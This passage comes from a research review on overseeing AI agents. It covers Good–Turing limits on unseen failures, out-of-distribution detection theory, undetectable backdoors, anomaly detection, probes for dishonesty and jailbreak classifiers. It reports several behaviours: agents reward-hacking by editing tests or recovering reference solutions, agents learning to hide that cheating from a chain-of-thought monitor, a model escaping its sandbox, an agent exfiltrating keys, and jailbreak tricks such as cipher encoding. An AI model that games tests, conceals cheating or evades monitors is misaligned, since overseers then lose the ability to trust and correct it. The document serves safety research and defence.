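*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a rule for when to stop testing an AI agent. The method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a failure of an unseen kind. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures that the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. Drawing sessions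 at random, they needed 3,045 on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of an unseen kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Catastrophic failures would require a far lower limit, which would take far more sessions to establish.

These estimates depend on how finely analysts divide failures into kinds. If they merged the 12 singletons into four broader kinds with three incidents each, the estimate would fall from 30% to zero. The estimate also concerns only recorded incidents, so it leaves out any kind of failure that agents always conceal.

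For AI models, the assumption most likely to fail is that incidents keep coming from one fixed distribution. Suppose the company replaces its model with a more capable one, and a fifth of the new model's incidents are of kinds the old model could not carry out. If the rest follow the old pattern, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. The company could not detect this increase from the 40 records. In a real example, OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox where earlier models had stopped.

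Li and colleagues can correct for some changes between testing and use. If difficult tasks will be twice as common in use as in testing, they count failures on those tasks double. But the developer has to know the ratio, and a more capable model may behave differently on the same tasks. They write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, because past sessions would carry no information about future ones.

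*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) finds a similar limit for AI models that search for new knowledge and then retrain on what they find. In that setting, the Good–Turing estimate describes how varied the current model's output is, not how much remains undiscovered over the whole process. A developer applying the estimate to incidents would likewise need a new count for each new model, starting from zero at its release.

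### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

An overseer that cannot judge a new kind of trajectory might at least notice that it is unfamiliar, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn to do this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper. The algorithm trains only on known classes, then must classify new cases from those classes correctly and flag everything else. The problem is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration.

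If the unknown data can be anything, the problem is not learnable. The proof relies on overlap between known and unknown cases. For example, an agent that copies a database to another server may be making a backup or stealing the data, and both may leave identical records. The best verdict depends on how often thefts produce such a record, which the algorithm cannot learn from training data that contains no thefts.

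Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues measure the flexibility of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success with enough data, but it does not for this problem. For standard fully connected neural networks, the problem is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

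Trajectories of limited length are finite in number, but this helps little. With a single known class, such as "normal", the available classifiers must then include almost every conceivable rule. With so many possible rules, an algorithm can establish that an input is normal only if that input was in its training data, and no developer can collect every normal trajectory.

Fang and colleagues also prove that when there are only finitely many possible distributions of known data, the problem is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each distribution, a single classifier must be nearly the best available both on the known data and on all the unknown data that might accompany them. This condition is plausible for images whose subject and style clearly differ from the known ones, but less so for sabotage that an agent has disguised as routine work. Fang and colleagues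 conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Under that standard, a developer facing an unknown failure may be unable to tell how much data is enough.

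The theorems show that no method of training an overseer can guarantee success against every possible new kind of failure, assuming the algorithm has no advance information about the unknown cases. They do not show that a particular detector will miss a particular failure, which has to be tested by experiment.

### What the theory of backdoors implies

An overseer might also try to verify in advance that a model contains no hidden bad behaviour. The clearest limits on this come from work on backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger but normally on almost all others.

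Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved. One construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The altered classifier checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

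Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for two training methods that use randomly generated features. With these methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the bank sees all the classifier's parameters and training data, because the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

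Testing a model's behaviour, however thoroughly, therefore cannot prove that no trigger exists. The same applies to an overseer bought from an outside company, which could contain a backdoor that lets certain trajectories pass. But the results concern backdoors that someone plants on purpose, and do not show that ordinary training produces them. No one has proved the stronger result for large language models.

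The results also leave open whether a defender can catch the backdoor when someone uses it, which is when a monitor operates. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. The defender must know roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection during use as a game:

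1. The attacker chooses an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

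The defence depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs and present either one as the original, and the defender could only guess which one was the original. This is the underdetermination problem again, and the random trigger is the extra assumption that lets the defender do better.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the functions. The defender wins by training copies of the suspect function. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender samples about 20,000 inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. By a known theorem, the prediction is wrong at most 5% of the time if the recorded answers are clean, and the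 chance that the sample includes any input where *f* and *f*\* differ is at most 2%. The copy therefore usually gives the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

With realistic computing power, an efficient defence against backdoors exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for general computer circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that the backdoor leaves no usable trace.

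*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors to a model that cooperates while it appears to be in training and misbehaves when it sees signs that it is not. The paper also explains where the analogy fails. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it is not random. Training a fresh copy may also reproduce the deception, because similar training produced it before. The positive theorem therefore does not guarantee a working monitor for deceptive models.

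The negative theorem does not rule out such a monitor either. Trained networks are hard to understand, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographically scrambled circuit. Developers can also watch the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. ARC suggests that this might make detection feasible.

### What a pretrained overseer already knows

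Most overseers today start as language models trained on a great deal of text about theft, fraud, deception and sabotage. If an agent deletes logs to hide a sabotaged test, such a model may recognise the cover-up without having seen an example of it in oversight training. In the counting example above, this knowledge would rule out nearly all of the 2⁹²⁴ rules before oversight training began.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper on reward hacking by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives some evidence for this. The monitor was GPT-4o with a short prompt to look for agents that tampered with or skipped software tests instead of writing working code, and it was not trained on examples. During the training of a more capable agent, it flagged hacks specific to particular tasks. In some, the agent recovered the reference solution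 from compiled files left in the environment. In another, the agent built its own version of a whole software library to replace the functions that checked its work.

OpenAI's monitors also flagged the agents' activity in the records of the Hugging Face break-in, despite its unusual form.

Both cases have limits as evidence. Baker and colleagues had told the monitor which general kind of cheating to expect. The monitor also relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning, in which the agent often stated its plan. For two widespread hacks whose frequency they could measure, the monitor's recall was 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it. For one of these hacks, in which the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, recall without the reasoning was 40%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there may be many hacks that neither they nor the monitor noticed.

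An oversight model may also have a concept but fail to apply it. A model with a concept of theft may not detect that a change to a configuration file makes a theft possible, particularly if the model it oversees is better at engineering. Further training on a few examples can also replace the concept with an accidental feature that the examples share. A truly new kind of harm may not fit any concept that people have written about.

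### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection takes another approach, which needs no dangerous examples. The developer collects normal cases, describes each one by a list of measurements *x*, and calculates how far a new case lies from the average. A common score is

score = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where μ is the average of the normal cases and Σ records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. With a single measurement, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If coding agents contact 3 outside servers per task on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a trajectory that contacts 8 scores 25. Because the score allows for correlations, it can also flag an unusual combination of measurements that are each normal on their own.

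The measurements can describe an agent's behaviour, such as its commands and network traffic, or the model's internal activations. Internal measurements could in principle reveal when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. ARC calls the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a detector of this type works for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They assume that all inputs are equally likely. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one input in a million goes through more than 30 questions. A backdoor that affects only a tiny share of inputs usually needs a long series of questions to single them out. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes too many questions, without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does.

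Thomas Read found a case in which looking for unusual internal activity fails. Two logical formulas give the same answer on every input except one, which triggers a backdoor in the second formula. Every component of the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single component does anything unusual on the trigger. A detector that checks the components one at a time therefore finds nothing. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes the backdoor, but nobody has a general way to find the right form for a neural network.

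Even a perfect measure of how unusual an output is would not show whether it is dangerous. Li and colleagues define the two separately, with one function for whether an output contains a failure and another for whether the failure is of a new kind. An output counts only if it meets both conditions. An anomaly detector replaces the judgement of failure with a measure of rarity. Because dangerous trajectories are so rare, nearly everything it flags will be harmless. False alarms increase when agents gain a new tool or take on a new type of work, which is also when new failures are most likely.

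Dangerous behaviour can also look ordinary. An agent that adds one subtle flaw to a large and otherwise good piece of code may score as normal on every measurement. If the supposedly normal data contain concealed misbehaviour, as OpenAI's logs did in the Astra case, the detector treats that behaviour as normal. An anomaly detector is therefore more useful for choosing what a person or a language model should review than for deciding what is dangerous. It can also flag cases unlike those another overseer was trained on.

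### Training against an overseer's verdict

This section has so far covered cases in which the overseen model does not respond to the overseer. Once a developer uses the overseer's verdicts as a training reward, the overseen model's behaviour shifts towards whatever the overseer misses.

In a simple model of this, an agent starts with three ways of handling a coding task. It works honestly 60% of the time, cheats in a way the overseer catches 30% of the time, and cheats in a way the overseer misses 10% of the time. The overseer's recall on cheating is 75%. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests without being flagged. Honest work passes half the time and cheating always does. If each round of training changes the share of each strategy in proportion to its average reward, the shares develop as follows:

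| | Honest work | Cheating the overseer catches | Cheating the overseer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After round 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| After round 3 | 43% | 0% | 57% |

After one round, the agent cheats less overall. But the unchanged overseer now has a recall of zero, because it detects none of the cheating that remains. What happens next depends on whether honest work or undetected cheating earns more reward. If honest work always passed and undetected cheating passed only half the time, the cheating would die out.

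Baker and colleagues tested this on coding tasks in which the agent could edit the tests but was instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the tests but failed after they undid the agent's changes to them. A GPT-4o monitor read only the agent's reasoning. When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent increasingly cheated and said so in its reasoning, and the monitor's recall was close to 100%.

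The agent then had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In one example, the agent reasoned plausibly about possible causes of a bug, then edited the test so that it would pass. Light training against the monitor was beneficial, but concealed cheating rose quickly from about a quarter of the way through the run.

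Hiding was unusually easy in this experiment, because the monitor could not see the agent's actions and the cheating was simple enough to do without written reasoning. Complicated schemes may be harder to hide. But Baker and colleagues could measure the concealed cheating only because they had built tasks where a program could detect it. Without such a check, a developer would have seen alarms disappear and honest solutions increase. For this reason, OpenAI recommends against strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning. Training on other signals, such as a lie detector's verdicts, could likewise make a model either honest or evasive.

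Reinforcement learning does not seem to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor when the reward is not based on that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined the training of some of the company's most capable models and found no material decline in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning.

Developers can create a weaker form of the same pressure without putting the verdict into the reward. OpenAI used its monitor's alarms to find and fix flaws in training tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that these fixes remove the opportunities for cheating that the monitor can detect and leave the others, which further training may then reinforce. They had found no evidence that this had happened. If it did, the next overseer would have fewer and fewer flagged cases to learn from.

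## Experiments with a handful of real examples, or none

A developer who has found a few real cases of a dangerous behaviour can immediately train an overseer on them. The overseer may often recognise the next case, although there is no theoretical guarantee that it will. Researchers have measured how often overseers trained this way recognise new cases by choosing behaviours whose examples are easy to collect and withholding most of the positive examples from training.

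### Training a probe on one to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained activation probes on two tasks. The first was to detect spam emails using the activations of Gemma-2-9b, a language model with 9 billion parameters, as it processed them. The second was to detect dishonest answers using the activations of the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which gave the answers. The prompts for the second task pressured the model to give false answers. For example, the user might say that their boss dates the Eiffel Tower to 1905 and that a helpful assistant must agree. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that the probe would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

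For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set, with equally many negatives, to an imbalanced one with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. They also tested the email probes on spam text messages. The table gives the average change from using the imbalanced set, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC out of 13:

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
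|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A simple model explains most of this. Suppose a probe looks along the line from the average negative activation to the average positive one, and individual cases vary around their class average with variance σ². With *n*₊ positives and *n*₋ negatives, the random error in that line has variance

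σ²/*n*₊ + σ²/*n*₋

With one positive and one negative, the variance is 2σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about σ², and adding more cannot bring it below σ² because that part comes from the single positive. With 100 of each, raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers the variance from 0.02σ² to about 0.011σ², which makes little difference because both values are already small. Adding negatives to a balanced set therefore helps at most as much as doubling both classes. The model does not explain why the recall gain on dishonest answers held up at 50 to 150 positives.

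The results for text messages are less encouraging. A probe trained with thousands of ordinary emails learns what ordinary email looks like, which may not help it with another kind of message. A developer who trains a probe on one agent's logs and uses it on another agent could have the same problem. The averages also somewhat overstate the performance a developer could expect, since a developer with ten positives would struggle to find out which five of the 13 designs work best.

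Spam is probably much easier to detect than concealed misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe it as a relatively simple concept for modern language models, and they removed emails that Gemma itself misjudged, so Gemma already recognised every remaining positive as spam. Researchers could apply that filter to sabotage only if they knew whether the model represents its own action as sabotage. The model also only reads the spam, whereas it would carry out sabotage itself. The honesty task is closer to sabotage because the model produces the false answer itself, but the pressure to lie is explicit in the prompt.

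In tests on Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven. This result may carry over better than the others.

### Training without labels

Tyagi and Heimersheim knew which of their examples were positive. A developer may have no reliable labels for some behaviours, such as subtle sabotage of code that reviewers cannot follow. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for this situation, which try to draw out knowledge already stored in a language model without giving it any answers.

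One such method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question about whether a case is suspicious and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then searches the model's activations on the two copies for a direction that gives them confident, opposite scores. If the model represents which answer is true, that direction may capture it.

Each case was a sequence of ten bash commands, the typed instructions that control many computers. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini attempted an ordinary task. In the malicious ones, it attempted to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task. Canavan and colleagues made the training data 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They had roughly 1,800 safe sequences for training, so a set that was 99% safe could contain at most about 18 malicious ones.

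When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It did not use the bash sequences at all, so their class balance could not affect it. Instead, it trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the probe would learn a general direction for truth. The probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version, where contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

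Even these figures may be too high. A method without labels finds a direction but does not identify which end of it means "malicious". Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher AUROC, which a developer without labels could not do. Also, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command from a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did, so a method could have gained some accuracy by detecting which model wrote the commands.

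A second test used solutions to school mathematics problems. Contrast-consistent search did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right. A developer monitoring a mostly well-behaved agent is closer to the case where every solution was right.

Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go unnoticed. People use these methods because they lack correct labels, so they can't measure a method's accuracy on the real task. They can test it on a benchmark with known answers, but most such benchmarks are balanced and would give an encouraging result. If a company used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, it could not tell from an absence of alarms whether the method worked, and it might discover a failure only after a catastrophe.

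### When keeping the natural imbalance helps

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, made a comparison with many more positives. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts for unsafe content, on prompts written in Taiwan. One training set had 7.18% unsafe prompts, which they describe as the natural rate, and the other was balanced. Both contained about 1,168 unsafe prompts, so they differed only in the number of safe ones. Converted into counts, the results were:

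| Training set | Safe prompts in training | Unsafe test prompts caught, of 133 | False alarms on 532 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | About 15,100 | 125 | 1 |
| Balanced | About 1,168 | 128 | 5 |

Training on the imbalanced set gave fewer false alarms and slightly lower recall. We would expect this if the extra safe prompts mainly made the classifier more reluctant to flag anything, and changing the threshold might have much the same effect. The area under the precision-recall curve did rise from 0.950 to 0.970, which suggests that ranking also improved somewhat. But the whole difference is three missed prompts and four false alarms.

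The "natural" rate also depends partly on the choice of sources. A language model produced nearly half of the unsafe prompts by rewriting safe ones, and most of the rest came from an internet forum. In the logs of a Taiwanese chatbot, Chu and colleagues confirmed only 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012, or about 0.2%, though their automated screening may have missed some.

The three studies appear to disagree about imbalance:

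| Study | Positives in training | Labelled? | Result with imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1–10 | Yes | Higher AUROC on the same kind of data |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 50–150 | Yes | Almost no change in AUROC |
| Chu and colleagues | About 1,168 | Yes | Fewer false alarms, slightly lower recall |
| Canavan and colleagues | 0 to about 18 | No | AUROC of 0.75 or less, except by transfer from another task |

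The results do not conflict, because the experiments changed different things. The first two studies kept the labelled positives and added negatives. Canavan and colleagues removed positives, and their methods had no labels to show which few cases were malicious. A developer with a handful of labelled positives should therefore keep the abundant negatives. With 50 or more positives, the main reason to keep the negatives is to limit false alarms. Without labels, a large collection of mostly safe trajectories is poor training data for an overseer, and a different kind of task with labels may work better if the model is large enough.

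### Negatives that are really positives

Extra negatives are useful only if they are harmless. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as its harmless examples. The researchers suspected that some were jailbreaks, so they read the 1,200 prompts that had led another model to produce toxic text. They found 54 jailbreaks in a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts. A developer who had ten known jailbreaks and treated that pool as harmless would have labelled more than five times as many jailbreaks safe as dangerous.

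Having people check the data does not fully solve this, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), using images of white blood cells, some of which were cancerous "blast" cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51% of the blasts, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance.

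A majority vote among several labellers can miss more blasts than a single labeller would. If each labeller has a 40% chance of recognising a particular blast, independently of the others, a majority of seven will recognise it only 29% of the time. In the 10% condition, the majority vote of seven students missed more blasts than a single student did on average.

Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the error in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. About a third of the images came with feedback on the right answer. The rest were the ones to be labelled, and 20% of those were always blasts. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback images and the form of the answer:

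- Some users saw 20% blasts in the feedback images and others saw 50%. With 50%, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error became more even.
- Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability. With 20% blasts in the feedback, pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the blasts. Averaged probabilities missed far fewer, because a hesitant "no" counted for less than a confident one.

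They also corrected the probabilities afterwards. If *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one, then

ln( *f*/(1 − *f*) ) = α · ln( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) + β

where the researchers fit α and β to the feedback images, whose true labels they know. Fitting the formula to each person separately backfired: with 20% blasts in the feedback, individual misses rose from between 35% and 40% to about 60%. Each person had seen few feedback images, which makes such a correction unstable. Averages of these corrected answers were still much too low. In one example, about 75% of the images that the crowd rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts really were blasts. With α = 1, a β of about 1.67 would turn a rating of 36% into 75%. After a second correction of this kind, fitted to the crowd's averages, the crowd missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the other cells.

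Image classifiers trained on these labels largely inherited the errors. The yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and classifiers trained on them missed 24%. Classifiers trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts in the 20% condition.

Dangerous trajectories make up far less than 10% of what human reviewers see, so reviewers could miss a larger share of them. To counter this, an AI company could mix known dangerous trajectories into their work, ask them how likely each trajectory is to be dangerous, and tell them afterwards which ones were known. But the known cases would have to resemble the unknown ones, since practice at spotting inserted backdoors may not help a reviewer notice a falsified test result.

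### Multiplying the cases that developers have observed

Extra negatives may help no more than doubling the positives would. Another option is to generate new positives from the real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini read between one and ten real spam emails and write new ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance fell again, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

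The probes had probably begun to fit the language model's style. Its procedure rejected exact duplicates, but many of the emails were still very similar. Probes that compare a case with the average of each class were harmed most, because near-copies shift the average. Probes that use only selected sparse features from the activations kept improving even at 20 times.

An earlier experiment found much larger benefits from multiplying examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies concentrate on reacting quickly to new jailbreaks, which were then defeating published defences within hours. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised how each example worked, then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier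 on these variants and ordinary prompts, and set its threshold so that it would refuse no more often than before.

The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions of them. For example, one strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained on repeated copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants.

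The contrast with the spam emails probably arises because a jailbreak combines a trick with a request, so a language model can keep the trick and work through a long list of different requests. A spam email has no such division, so the model had to invent all the variety itself. Peng and colleagues also trained a whole language model instead of a probe, and scripts produced many of their test attacks, which may have made the attacks unusually uniform.

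Rapid response requires the company to notice the first successful attack, and the researchers caution against relying on it alone where a single failure could do great harm. Anthropic later made it one part of its safeguards against the misuse of its models for weapons, alongside classifiers that block content in real time. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic says it expects people to discover new jailbreaks and plans to keep improving its defences.

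Later researchers have automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the anomaly score described in the previous section to find prompts unlike anything in the training data, and updated a small classifier on them. The classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

The security company Sangfor has run a fuller version in its products since April 2026, which Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe. The process starts when staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples:

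1. For a new jailbreak technique, language models work out its rewriting rules and apply them to stored requests from ten categories of harm. They also rewrite harmless requests, so that the classifier does not learn to block everything written in, say, classical Chinese. For a new category of harm, such as help with illegal gambling, they write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic. This produces about 4,000 samples.
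2. The classifier currently in use judges each sample eight times. The system keeps every sample that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and a portion of the easy ones.
3. The system trains a new classifier on these samples and those from all earlier threats, then tests it on both the new threat and the old ones.

The second step corrects for the old classifier's errors. The old classifier caught only 43% of the gambling requests and wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play. After retraining, it caught 99% of the gambling requests with a false positive rate of 1.5%, and its false positive rate on role-play fell to 1.7%. Training on all 4,000 samples worked about as well, but training only on the difficult ones was clearly worse.

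Each round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the samples are weak in that language. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on six of the threats. Its anomaly detector never flagged two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to block them.

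*StepShield* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. It starts from incidents such as one in which an agent copied secret access keys to an outside server while moving data. The researchers split each incident into the legitimate task, the pattern of the violation and the smallest action that counts as a violation, and used 127 such patterns to generate a data set.

Sangfor's records also show that training its classifier on one threat did little to prepare it for the next. Ming and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The original classifier scored 58 on requests disguised with mathematical symbols. It scored 69 after retraining on five other threats, two of them also jailbreaks, and 97 once the training data included the disguised requests themselves. On gambling, its score rose from 52 to 60 after retraining on three other threats, and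 to 99 once gambling examples were added.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) found a starker version of this in eight weeks of incident reports from an AI agent system in everyday use. The system's defences, which were software tests and automatic checks rather than trained overseers, stopped 87% of past incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones.

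## Experiments with manufactured examples of dangerous behaviour

An oversight model that learns only from past incidents cannot be trained in time to catch the first one. To train it earlier, developers have to manufacture examples of the dangerous behaviour. People can write them by hand, a language model can write them from a description, or an agent can act them out in a test environment.

### People as the source of examples

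In 2022 the non-profit Redwood Research tested adversarial training in a project that Paul Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless task with a clear definition of failure. A language model continued a short piece of fiction by one sentence. A classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury, and letting one through counted as the catastrophe.

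The classifier first learned from about 166,000 excerpts of fan fiction, a tenth of them injurious. Contractors then searched for injurious sentences that it would let through, and the researchers added the results to its training data in three rounds:

| Source of the new excerpts | Number | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrasing the hand-written ones | 12,514 | 21% |
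| Contractors using a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Training on all three sets roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after the training, but these counts are too small to detect even a halving of the true miss rate. The threshold was also so low that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That is workable for a filter, because the generator can propose another sentence, but not when people have to read every alarm.

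Redwood later called its first announcement of the results too positive. Using the tool, one of its researchers took about 40 minutes to construct a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. Most of the training examples had been far milder. Redwood had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, and the easiest way was to write a borderline case. It had also retrained the classifier only once during the final round, so contractors could keep reusing a few tricks. The researchers suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to tell which examples the contractors had written. In hindsight, they thought they should have rewarded the most blatant examples and retrained after every small batch.

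### Generating examples from a list of harms

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are trained mostly on data generated by language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written list of harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and a list of harmless neighbouring ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list, a classifier could learn to block chemistry in general.

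A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for every item and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from other sources. One classifier then learns to judge prompts, and another learns to judge the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

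The researchers invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. A later version, with a longer harmless list, more varied data and new thresholds, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It blocked more than 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts made with techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Recall rose with the amount of training data and the number of rewriting methods.

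Anthropic's web page on the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a public trial that February in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking the system. It held for five days, but in the last two days of the trial four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, people who could keep trying found a weakness that thousands of artificial attempts had not revealed.

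Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers therefore had one classifier read the prompt and the answer together. To cut costs, they later put a cheaper overseer in front of it, first a small language model and then an activation probe. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

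| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
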